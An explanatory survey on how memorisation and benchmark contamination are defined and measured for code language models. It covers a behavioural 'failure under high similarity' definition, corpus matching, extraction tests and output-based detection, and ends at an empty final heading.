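# Harmful memorisation in language models, defined as failure under high similarity

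## What does "failure under high similarity" mean?

A language model (a system trained to predict text) can write computer code because its training text contains a lot of code. When it produces a correct program, it may have built the program from the task description or reproduced a solution from its training text. Someone who sees only the program usually can't tell which, partly because correct programs for the same task tend to look alike.

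*Harmful memorisation* occurs when a model solves a programming task but fails a slightly changed version of it, writing a program that is still close to the original solution. In *Memorize or Generalize?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and UC San Diego, shorten this to "failure under high similarity". The paper has gone through three versions that differ a good deal, and this section explains the definition in the third, from October 2026.

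### Benchmarks, tests and pass@1

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a way of marking the answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, an early and widely used benchmark built at OpenAI to test a model named Codex. Each of its 164 hand-written problems gives the model the first line of a function (its name and inputs) and a short description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. For each problem, the benchmark also stores a *reference solution* (a correct program for the task) and several *unit tests*, 7.7 on average.

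A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output. For example, another benchmark, MBPP+, includes the test `assert decimal_to_binary(8) == '1000'` for a task about binary numbers. A program fails this test if it turns 8 into anything other than the string 1000.

Tests are a better measure of correctness than similarity to a reference solution, because a correct program can take many forms, most of which would score poorly in a comparison. Chen, Tworek and colleagues also found that wrong programs from Codex often shared more text with the reference than correct ones did. Similarity and correctness must therefore be measured separately, and identifying harmful memorisation requires both measurements.

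The usual headline score is *pass@1*, the share of tasks whose first generated program passes all the unit tests. It is the simplest case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. If researchers generate n programs for a task and c of them pass, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which for k = 1 comes to c/n. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

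A wrong program can pass if the tests don't expose its errors. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) added tests to HumanEval, and pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3% because some programs that had passed were wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use two benchmarks, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. MBPP+ has 378 tasks and adds tests in the same way to MBPP, an older set of short Python tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder tasks that use a wide range of software libraries.

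### Memorisation and contamination in the ordinary sense

Memorisation is normally defined in relation to training data. The core definition in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is that a model has memorised a training sequence if it can reproduce that sequence when given a suitable prompt. Some researchers require a word-for-word match, while others accept a near one. A "counterfactual" variant compares the model's predictions with those it would make if its training data had not included the passage. Applying these definitions in full requires some knowledge of what the model trained on.

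Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions, including paraphrases and translations, in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes: web crawls that pick up the benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that restate the problems, later training sets full of benchmark-like questions, and developers who deliberately add test items to raise the score.

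Contamination and memorisation often occur together. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks. But exposure can help a model even when it recites nothing. OpenAI compares this to giving students the exam questions and answers beforehand. They may not memorise the answers, but they will still do better than students who never saw them. A model can also recite without contamination, if the benchmark asks for a stock textbook solution.

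*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) also uses the exam comparison, with two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and one with prior access to the answer key. When a developer keeps a model's weights private, outside probing can't rule out overlap between its training data and the benchmark, and Angulo and colleagues conclude that the truthful entry under "contaminated?" is often "unknown".

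### The three conditions

The behavioural definition sets aside what the model saw in training and looks at what the model writes when the task changes. It needs a pair of tasks: the original, and a *nearby task*, which is the original after a small edit that makes the old answer wrong. A model shows harmful memorisation on the pair if

1. it solves the original task;
2. it fails the nearby task;
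3. the program it writes for the nearby task is highly similar to the reference solution of the *original* task.

Requiring a model to pass the original task excludes models that can't program at the required level. If a model fails both tasks, its failure on the nearby one is not evidence of rigidity. Requiring failure on the nearby task excludes the harmless case in which the model reuses familiar code and the code is right. The similarity requirement is meant to exclude failures unrelated to the old solution.

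Chen, Zhang and colleagues compute similarity from the text of the two programs and from their parsed structure, but they set no cut-off above which a program counts as "highly similar". The definition therefore describes the behaviour clearly but leaves it vague exactly when a single program is an instance of it. Their score, the Harmful Memorization Index, does not need a cut-off because it multiplies average similarity by the share of accuracy lost, without classifying individual programs as copies or non-copies.

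### One task, three answers

Task 330 of BigCodeBench is to write a function that generates a list of random whole numbers and finds the k largest, using Python's standard `heapq` module. The reference solution finds them with a single call, `heapq.nlargest(k, numbers)`. The nearby task is to find the k *smallest*. Its reference solution calls `heapq.nsmallest` instead and is otherwise the same, so the variable that holds the smallest numbers is still named `largest_numbers`.

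Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a code-writing model from Alibaba, passed the original and failed the nearby task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues print both task descriptions and both reference solutions, but not the program that failed. The three answers below are therefore constructed illustrations and not the model's output. Suppose that the random list is 42, 7, 88, 15, 63 and that k is 2. The step that selects the numbers might look like this:

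```python
# Correct adaptation: gives [7, 15]
result = heapq.nsmallest(k, numbers)

# Recited old answer: gives [88, 63]
result = heapq.nlargest(k, numbers)

# Unrelated failure: gives 7
result = numbers[0]
for candidate in numbers:
    if candidate < result:
        result = candidate
```

Given the earlier pass on the original, the recited answer meets all three conditions because it fails and is the old solution. The unrelated failure comes from a different mistake. The program finds only the smallest number when the task required the k smallest, and it uses a loop that looks nothing like the old call to `heapq`.

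The correct adaptation differs from the old reference solution in one function name. By any measure of text or structure, it is almost as close to the old solution as the recited answer is, so similarity can't distinguish adapting from reciting here. The unit tests make that distinction, and similarity then helps distinguish one failure from the other.

Even there, the definition is rough, because it also counts some failed attempts at the new task. Task 279 of MBPP+ asks for the nth decagonal number, which is 4n² − 3n. The nearby task asks for the nth *dodecagonal* number, which is 5n² − 4n. For n = 3, the right answers are 27 and 33. If a model's program returns 27 on the nearby task, it has solved the old task instead. If the model writes 5n² − 3n, which returns 36, it has made a slip in attempting the new formula, and the program would fail both tasks. But the code is nearly identical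 to the old solution, so this too is a failure under high similarity. Running the failed program on the *old* task's tests could tell the two cases apart, but the three conditions don't include that check.

### The four combinations

When a model has solved the original task, its answer to the nearby task may pass or fail, and may or may not resemble the original reference solution.

| | Passes the nearby task | Fails the nearby task |
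|---|---|---|
| **Similar to the old solution** | Benign reuse: the model kept the familiar code and changed what needed changing | Harmful memorisation: the model stayed with the old solution, or close to it, when it no longer fitted |
| **Dissimilar to the old solution** | Fresh solution: the model solved the new task by another route | Generic failure: the model got the task wrong for some reason unconnected with the old solution |

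Chen, Zhang and colleagues interpret a model's averages in the same way. High similarity with little loss of accuracy suggests benign reuse, and a large loss with low similarity suggests generic failure. Only high similarity combined with a large loss points to harmful memorisation.

The categories only suggest why a model failed, because an answer can be put in the wrong one. The dodecagonal slip is an ordinary error that is counted as harmful memorisation. The opposite mistake is also possible, because similarity is measured against the benchmark's stored solution, not the model's own earlier answer. Suppose a task asks for the k largest numbers and allows any method. A model solves it by sorting the list from high to low and taking the first k, while the reference solution uses `heapq`. When asked for the k smallest, the model writes the same high-to-low sort again. It has repeated its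 old answer exactly, but the program looks little like the reference, so it is counted as a generic failure.

### No claim about the training data

The claim was stronger in the 2025 version of the paper. According to its abstract, models tend to memorise a problem and its solution together in training, and the drop in performance on changed problems was a sign of this. In the October 2026 version, Chen, Zhang and colleagues do not claim that any given task was in the training data. They describe their index as a diagnostic of behaviour rather than direct evidence of training-set memorisation.

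In one experiment, the researchers trained models further on one part of BigCodeBench and computed the index on another part that the training had left out. The index rose, but not because the models had memorised the solutions to the test tasks, since the extra training didn't contain them. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign that the models had come to rely more on learned solution patterns, or had become worse at adapting to an altered task.

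Showing that a model has memorised something in the ordinary sense requires resources that most researchers don't have. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used open models whose training data is public. They paired each model with another that was as similar as possible but had not been trained on the code in question. They counted a function as memorised only if the model exposed to it reproduced it and the partner did not. In one comparison on Python functions, the exposed model (OLMo-3-32B) wrote near-verbatim copies of 1.6% of the functions, and its partner did so for 1.2%. Most of the apparent copying would therefore probably have happened without that exposure, either because near-identical code was elsewhere in the training data or because the code was easy to guess from its context.

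Alibaba and Meta release the weights of the Qwen and Llama models that Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested, but not the full training data, so outsiders can't set up such a comparison for them. The behavioural test needs only a runnable model, but it doesn't show why the model failed. A model that writes `nlargest` when the task says "smallest" may have memorised task 330, picked up a strong habit from thousands of unrelated programs that select the top few items of a list, or given too little weight to the one changed word. Angulo and colleagues class the habit as a separate kind of contamination, "distributional", in which the test item is new but its pattern is so common in training that the model can skip the reasoning. The narrower definition of contamination given above excludes it.

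### What "harmful" covers

The harm here is a misleading benchmark score and brittle behaviour, whereas in other research on memorisation the harm is mostly to people's privacy or copyright.

If a model passes task 330 but fails when "largest" becomes "smallest", the pass is evidence of something narrower than the ability to pick items out of a list by whatever rule the task gives, yet it still gets full credit under pass@1. The failure also affects whoever uses the program. The recited answer to the k-smallest task runs without an error and returns a list of the right length, made up of numbers from the input, so someone who didn't check the values could easily accept it.

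Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on how memorisation can hide a failure to learn. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels, where most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The background is easier to learn, so the classifier learns it first and gets the exceptions wrong. The paper also describes a simulation in which a misleading cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the examples had no random details of their own, the classifier had to learn the real feature to get the exceptions right, and it then did well on new data. Once the examples had such details, the classifier used them to memorise the exceptions. It reached zero training error without ever learning the real feature, and it failed on new examples where the cue pointed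 to the wrong label.

That result is about small classifiers and doesn't show that code models work the same way, but it makes it plausible that a model can get every familiar item right without having learned the rule. Neither harm in task 330 depends on that mechanism. Even if the model was never trained on the task and wrote `nlargest` by default, the score still overstates what it can do and the user still gets the wrong numbers.

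## What do overlap-based measures count?

Most earlier research on memorisation in code models leaves the task unchanged and looks for *surface overlap*, which is shared text or code structure that can be measured without running a program. *Corpus matching* compares a benchmark with a training corpus, the text a model learned from, to show whether the model could have been trained on a task. *Extraction* compares a model's output with a known text to show whether the model can reproduce it. Researchers often conflate the two, but a model may be unable to reproduce text from its corpus and may produce text that was not in it.

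### Searching a corpus for shared text

Developers usually search for *n-grams*, or runs of n consecutive tokens, that a training document shares with a benchmark item. A token is the unit of text a model processes, typically a word or part of one. If the shared run is long enough, the developer counts a match and usually deletes the document.

Developers disagree on how long a match must be to count. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, surveyed the methods AI companies have published and found n-gram lengths from 10 to 20. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters instead. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search that requires a match of at least 8 tokens, then extends it token by token.

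Benchmark text needs some preparation to keep stock phrases from matching. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, lowercases the benchmark text, removes common words such as "the", splits the rest into 13-grams, and then discards exam instructions and other boilerplate.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, turn matches into a verdict on each benchmark question. They take every 50-character string that begins at the start of a word, search the corpus for it, and compute

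$$\eta = \frac{\text{strings found in the corpus}}{\text{strings in the question}}.$$

A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between.

For example, one MBPP task reads "Write a python function to count positive numbers in a list." The sentence has 60 characters, so only three such strings fit, starting at "Write", "a" and "python". If a web page contains the exact sentence, the search finds all three strings and the question is dirty. If the page has "Create" instead of "Write", two of the three remain (67%) and the question is suspicious. If the only change is a capital P in "Python", the question is clean, because the search is case-sensitive and all three strings contain that letter.

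By this standard, Xu and colleagues found no dirty HumanEval questions in the Pile, a public corpus of web pages, books and code. They searched only for the questions, so they would have missed solutions that appeared without the wording of the task. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, they searched for the passages that the questions are about, and 40.1% of the sampled entries were dirty in a later and larger web corpus.

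Searches for benchmark solutions can also match stock phrases. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a dataset of industrial source code, reports a 13-token search that removed 907 of 404,720 files. Of those, 380 matched a single benchmark task because they shared a generic way of partitioning a list in PHP. Most of the removed files were probably not copies of anything in the benchmark.

### Matching whole programs

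A programmer can rename every variable without changing what a program does, and this defeats an exact search. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, therefore compared structure as well as text. They looked for the reference solutions of MBPP and HumanEval in the Pile and in the Stack, a corpus of openly licensed source code. For each solution, the search has four steps:

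1. Slide a window of the solution's length through the corpus, one character at a time. Score each stretch by its *edit distance* from the solution, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The researchers convert this to a similarity score from 0 to 100.
2. Keep the 500 closest programs.
3. Score those again with Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in students' programs. Dolos parses each program into a syntax tree, which ignores variable names and layout, and counts the fragments that the two trees share.
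4. Take the higher of the two scores. A solution that scores 100 counts as "seen".

The text score and the structure score each detect copies that the other misses. One task was to check whether all the numbers in a list are different. A function in the corpus had the same form but dealt with graphs, and it scored 79 on text and 93 on structure. A near-copy of another solution scored 91 on text but 0 on structure, because most of it was commented out and the parser skips comments.

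Riddell and colleagues found 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and 3.6% of MBPP's in the Pile. The Stack contained 18.9% of HumanEval's and 20.8% of MBPP's, although its developers had already used string matching to remove both benchmarks.

The label "seen" can slightly overstate exposure. For the MBPP task on counting positive numbers, the reference solution tests whether each number is at least zero. One program in the Stack tests whether each number is at most zero, so it counts the wrong numbers, yet it scored 100 because the two programs have the same structure. The search also misses some exposure, because it covers only one correct solution per task and only the parts of each corpus most likely to contain Python code.

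Closer matches predicted better performance. StarCoderBase-15.5B, a model trained on the Stack, solved 72% of MBPP tasks in the tenth with the closest matches and 22% in the tenth with the most distant. When the researchers removed the seen tasks, its MBPP accuracy fell from 41.6% to 33.8%.

Exposure to solutions in the Stack is a good explanation for StarCoderBase's success on the MBPP tasks they solve. Solutions could also turn up in a corpus because they are short and common, which would mean the tasks are easy. Riddell and colleagues tested this with CodeGen-NL-16B, which had trained on the Pile instead. It solved 19.6% of MBPP overall but only 11.5% of the 104 tasks whose solutions were in the Stack, while StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the same 104. The tasks were therefore not easy for a model that had mostly not seen their solutions. The check is much weaker on HumanEval, where 16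 of the 20 solutions found in the Pile were also in the Stack.

### Wider searches and looser matches

In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) extended the search to 83 software-engineering benchmarks, which they compared with the training data of the StarCoder models. For each pair of benchmark and training items, they divided the number of distinct two-token sequences the items shared by the number in the two combined, and flagged pairs that scored above 0.7. Experienced programmers then inspected the 6,643 flagged pairs by hand.

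Leak rates averaged 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. But the rate was 10.6% for SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark that OpenAI later stopped reporting, and 100% for QuixBugs, a small set of buggy programs. On APPS, a set of programming problems, StarCoder-7B's pass@1 was 4.9 times higher on leaked tasks than on the rest. That ratio alone doesn't show how much of the gap came from leaked tasks being easier.

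Other researchers compare the tasks themselves, because two correct solutions to one task may look nothing alike. In *TRACER*, Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) use a language model to grade each pair of tasks as functionally identical, nearly identical, sharing only their logic, or unrelated. For example, finding the largest number in a list is nearly identical to finding the largest number and its position. They then drop trivial tasks, such as computing an average, because these appear in many tutorials.

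Di and colleagues tested the procedure on 540 hand-labelled pairs. It achieved an F1 score of 0.92 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect), against 0.65 for the older method of Riddell and colleagues, which missed 43% of the contaminated pairs. Some of that gap comes from the labels, because 128 of the 265 pairs labelled as contaminated shared only their logic, a much looser relation than a matching program.

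If the matching relation is loose enough, almost every benchmark task has a match in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 GB of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", which are training items from which a model could learn enough to solve the benchmark task. They found at least one for every MBPP task and for 76% of the tasks from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

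Of the MBPP duplicates that were classified, about 43% posed a different problem that the same algorithm solves, and 4% posed the logical complement of the benchmark task. A nearby task that reverses a condition is related to its original in much the same way, so a task that counts as new in the behavioural test could count as a duplicate under an overlap-based measure.

Training on loose duplicates doesn't seem to raise scores through recall of particular answers. After Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MBPP, its accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points on that half and 7 on the other half. Training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the half used for training and 9 on the other.

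### Getting a model to reproduce a text

Extraction, unlike corpus matching, runs the model. The standard version comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They take a passage from the training data, give the model everything except the last 50 tokens, and let it continue with the most probable token at each step. The passage is *extractable* if the model produces all 50 missing tokens (about 25 words) exactly. In their example, a model is trained on the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If it continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

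Some passages are so predictable that any decent model could finish them, even without having trained on them. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues prompted two models of similar size with text from GPT-Neo's training data. The GPT-2 model, which had trained on different data, completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. The GPT-Neo model completed 40%. The sample deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times in the corpus, so 40% is not the share of the whole corpus that GPT-Neo can recite.

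The result also depends on the length of the prompt. With 50 tokens of context, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the passages, and with 450 tokens it completed 65%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives this as one reason why extraction under-counts memorisation. It also notes that a longer prompt can only draw out text that the model has memorised.

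An exact-match test rejects a copy that differs by a single comma. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a graded alternative, the share of positions at which the model's token equals the original's. A substituted word lowers this score only slightly, but an inserted word can lower it a lot because it shifts every token after it.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use edit distance between tokens, which handles both. They also replace the single most likely continuation with a probability. For an exact match this is the product of the probabilities of the missing tokens, each given all the text before it:

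$$p = \prod_{t} \Pr(\text{token}_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens}).$$

They count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.001. In one example, Llama 1 13B reads the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Its most likely continuation differs slightly from the book, so the older test, which requires that continuation to match exactly, finds no memorisation. But the exact text has a probability of 0.143, so the model would produce it about once in seven attempts. Adding the probabilities of two near-copies brings the total to 0.358. Counting near-copies also raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

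Probabilities can also reveal small changes that a yes-or-no result would hide. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) uses them to compare the same passage with and without its surrounding text.

### The shortest prompt that works

A developer can hide memorisation from a completion test by instructing the model not to recite. For that reason, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose searching for the shortest prompt that elicits a text. Their *adversarial compression ratio* is

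$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{tokens in the text}}{\text{tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly}}.$$

In the experiments, a training text counts as memorised if the ratio of its length to that of the shortest prompt that elicits it is above 1. If the shortest such prompt for a 20-token text has 4 tokens, the ratio is 5. The reasoning is that the prompt is too short to contain the text, so the rest must come from the model's weights.

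In one test, researchers asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quote and added two tokens found by an automatic search. The model responded with a particular sixteen-word quotation. An instruction not to give famous quotes blocked the plain request, but another short string still produced the quotation.

The definition covers only text that is known to be in the training data. This restriction matters because a request to count from 1 to 1,000 has a very high ratio, although the model needs to recall very little. Schwarzschild and colleagues place such cases in a grey area outside their main concern, which is creative writing. The grey area is larger for code, because a lot of code is regular enough to follow from a short description.

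### Detection from the model's output alone

Output-distribution detection needs neither a corpus nor a known answer. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, start from the idea that a model which has memorised an answer will keep giving it, even when the sampling settings leave room for variety. Their method, CDD, works as follows:

1. Generate the model's most likely answer to a task.
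2. Generate 50 more answers with some randomness.
3. Count how many of the 50 are close to the most likely answer. "Close" means an edit distance of no more than 5% of the longest answer's length, which CDD caps at 100 tokens, so at most 5 edits.
4. Label the task as leaked if the close answers make up more than 1% of the total.

With 50 samples, one close answer is 2% of the total, so a single near-repeat is enough to meet the threshold. Dong and colleagues justify this low threshold by calculating that if each token has a probability of 0.95, the chance of producing the same 100 tokens again is below 1%. This reasoning holds for long answers, but many benchmark solutions are short. A 20-token program whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99 would recur about 82% of the time, whether the model had memorised it or found the task easy.

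Dong and colleagues tested CDD on models they had deliberately contaminated. It classified 71.5% of the code cases correctly, compared with 56.3% for the best of the other methods.

In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) got much worse results with smaller models of 70 to 410 million parameters. After fine-tuning that adjusted less than 0.2% of the parameters, CDD did no better than chance, even when the training set contained each leaked item ten times. The models had learned from the items, but their answers still varied. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, detected the same contamination in the largest model with an accuracy of 67% to 78%, depending on the benchmark. When Sela retrained all the parameters of that model, CDD's accuracy rose to 96% on a set of school mathematics problems and 72% on HumanEval. CDD therefore detects when a model's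 outputs have converged on one answer, which training on leaked items doesn't always cause.

### Exposure, and what follows from it

Unlike the behavioural test, a corpus match can show that a model was trained on a task, provided that the match is real and the corpus was used to train the model. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the task was absent, because most searches miss paraphrases and translations, as *K2-Horizon* acknowledges. Extracting a long text from a model can also support the claim that it was trained on that text, if a similar model trained without the text can't produce it.

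But exposure doesn't show that the model remembers anything. One MBPP task asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on. Programs similar to its solution appear at least ten times in the Stack, but StarCoderBase still got it wrong, adding every whole number below n.

The table lists these methods alongside the behavioural definition from the October 2026 version of *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

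| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Cut-off | Evidence of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram or substring search | Does the corpus contain this text? | Training corpus | Commonly 8–20 tokens or 50 characters | Direct, for close copies |
| Program matching (Riddell and colleagues) | Does the corpus contain a program like the reference solution? | Training corpus, reference solution | Similarity score of 100 | Direct, apart from false matches |
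| Task matching (Di and colleagues) | Does the corpus contain the same task or a related one? | Training tasks, a language model as judge | The judge's grade | Direct for the same task, loose for a related one |
| Extraction | Can the model continue a known passage? | The passage, and the model's output or token probabilities | 50 exact tokens, or a probability of 0.001 | Strong if a comparable model without that training fails |
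| Adversarial compression | Can a prompt shorter than the text elicit it? | The text, the model's weights | Ratio above 1 | Assumed from the start |
| Output distribution (CDD) | Does the model keep giving nearly the same answer? | Sampled answers | More than 1% of samples close to the likeliest answer | Indirect |
| Harmful memorisation (Zhang and colleagues) | Does the model fail a nearby task with code close to the old solution? | A runnable model, paired tasks with tests, the original reference solution | None for a single program | None |

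## Why can similarity mislead in both directions?

A model can write a program that closely resembles an existing one without having memorised it, because there are often only a few sensible ways to write a correct program. It can also learn logic from one particular program and reproduce it in code that looks quite different. A search based on similarity therefore produces false alarms and misses real cases, and raising its threshold reduces the false alarms but increases the misses.

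### Why correct programs look alike

Some of the similarity between programs comes from the programming language. In Java, every statement must be inside a method and every method inside a class, with fixed keywords and punctuation around them. Libraries narrow the choice further, since programs must call their functions by name. A Python programmer who wants the k largest numbers and knows `heapq` will write `heapq.nlargest(k, numbers)`, perhaps with different variable names. Some tasks also have a standard answer. Almost any short program for the nth decagonal number will contain 4n² − 3n. And many programs contain boilerplate, such as the lines that open a file, which programmers have no reason to vary.

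Programmers also repeat themselves when the language doesn't force them to. In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo and colleagues (2018) found that Java was significantly more repetitive than English even after accounting for grammar in several ways. They conclude that people partly choose to write repetitive code, which makes sense if others have to read and maintain it.

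Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, measured how much of a project a programmer could assemble by pasting in fragments of existing code. They collected 6,000 projects in C, C++ and Java, about 420 million lines, and split each into overlapping runs of a fixed number of tokens. A token is redundant if at least one run that contains it also occurs elsewhere in the collection. In their example, one project contains `if ((path[dlen] == '/'))` and another contains `while (path[dlen] == '/')`. Both contain the 8-token run `(path[dlen] == '/')`, so with runs of 8 tokens, 8 of the 11 tokens in the first project's code are redundant.

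The table gives the median percentage of redundant tokens in a project. In each cell, the left figure requires identical text, and the right figure allows consistent renaming of variables and functions.

| Length of run | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about one line) | 63.3 / 98.3 | 54.5 / 97.9 | 69.5 / 98.2 |
| 20 tokens | 7.8 / 59.5 | 3.2 / 48.1 | 9.6 / 72.2 |
| 35 tokens | 4.1 / 14.8 | 0.9 / 9.8 | 3.9 / 23.0 |
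| 77 tokens | 2.0 / 4.5 | 0.1 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 4.9 |

Most short stretches of code have a match somewhere once the comparison allows renaming. At 20 tokens, or two to three lines, renaming raises the median match rate in Java from 9.6% to 72.2%. Gabel and Su, who excluded duplicate files, interpret the increase as mostly incidental similarity. Tools such as Dolos, which Riddell and colleagues used to match programs by structure, also ignore variable names, so they may pick up incidental matches too. At 77 tokens, very little code matches with or without renaming, and the matches that remain are more likely to be deliberate copying.

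A match of ten lines is therefore much better evidence of copying than a match of two, and the solution to a short benchmark task may be only a few lines long. Gabel and Su didn't study Python. Their collection of code is also tiny compared with current training data, but a larger collection can only add matches, so their figures probably understate how much of a new program already exists somewhere.

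AI tools could have made code more uniform since then. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared snapshots of 50 Java and Python projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. Similarity between functions in the same project fell in Java and didn't change significantly in Python. The researchers didn't compare projects with each other, so code may still have become more similar across projects.

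### How plagiarism detectors handle common code

Teachers who look for copied homework have the same difficulty, because every student in the class is solving the same task. Moss, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programs, ignores any passage that appears in too many submissions. According to the documentation of plagcheck, a package for use with Moss, this leaves passages that two programs share and few others contain. The teacher can also supply a *base file*, such as the assignment template, whose code Moss then ignores. False positives still occur, for instance when two students use the same public library. The recommended procedure is to start with the highest-ranked pairs and work down until a large share of the matches are false.

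A score that compares one output with one reference solution can't correct for common code fragments, because identifying them requires comparison with other programs. The higher similarity that Zhang and colleagues report for code-specialised models may therefore reflect a better command of the usual idioms rather than memorisation.

GitHub (2021) made a similar correction by hand for Copilot, its code-completion tool. During an internal trial, Copilot made 453,780 Python suggestions to employees. An automatic search found 473 that shared a run of at least 60 words and symbols with the training code, counting any part of the run that the user had already typed. Of these, 185 were distinct. The analyst set aside 144 of the distinct suggestions because they were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual way of doing something, such as parsing a Wikipedia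 list with a particular library. GitHub compares the last group to someone announcing that they are taking out the trash, using the same words as many other people without quoting them.

That left 41 recitations, or about one for every ten weeks that an employee used the tool. By this standard, more than three quarters of the distinct matches were false alarms, even though Gabel and Su found little incidental similarity at a length of 60 tokens. The two results are compatible. Although long matches are rare, a search through hundreds of thousands of suggestions will still find some, and most of those may be innocent.

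Discounting common code works less well for language models than for students, because a student may copy from a single classmate, while a model tends to memorise text that occurs many times in its training data. All 41 of Copilot's recitations appeared in at least 10 files, and 35 appeared in more than 100. One was the text of the GNU General Public License, which occurred more than 700,000 times in Copilot's training data. A filter that dropped every common passage would reduce false alarms, but it would also drop most of the text that Copilot had memorised.

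### Guessed and recalled text

Predictable passages also cause false alarms in extraction tests. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) studied passages from the Pythia models' training data for which the models, given the first 32 tokens, could produce the next 32 exactly. It classes a passage as *guessed* if at least roughly half the continuation is predictable from the prompt, for example because the text repeats itself, and the rest as *recalled*.

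They then tested whether the distinction corresponds to a difference inside the models. For each passage, they recorded the *attention weights*, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. They trained small neural networks to sort passages into guessed, recalled and non-memorised from these weights alone. The networks reached an F1 score of at least 0.89 on all three categories, compared with 0.65 on the worst category of an earlier four-way scheme. The three-way scheme still did better after a correction for four categories being harder to separate than three. Guessed passages depended more on the models' lower layers, where the attention weights linked repeated parts of the text. Recalled passages depended more on the final layers.

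Dentan and colleagues conclude that the models guess a significant proportion of extractable passages. The models may also have memorised them, since the passages were in the training data, but an exact completion is weak evidence of memorisation if the model could have guessed it. Code is especially easy to guess because its strict syntax limits what can come next.

Testing a model on text that it can't have memorised can help estimate how much guesswork contributes. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after that data ended. Given 50 tokens of each passage, the model exactly reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84% calculated from the later ones. Predictability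 could therefore account for about 24% of the apparent memorisation. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the later passages was text that the training data did contain.

The same check reveals a problem with the memorisation test proposed by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which searches for the shortest prompt that elicits a text. Cooper and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and found a prompt shorter than the line. They also found a prompt shorter than a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The short prompt therefore doesn't show that the model memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

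Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. They score each text, for instance by the probability that the model will produce it. If there are N control texts that the model can't have memorised, the test value for a candidate text s is

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}.$$

They claim memorisation only if this value is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 99 controls, a candidate that outscores all of them has a value of 1/100, so the test can support a claim at a rate of 1% but not at 0.1%. The guarantee depends on how well the controls match the candidate. If the candidate is a routine function and the controls are unusual ones, the test will classify predictability as memorisation.

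### Memorisation without matching text

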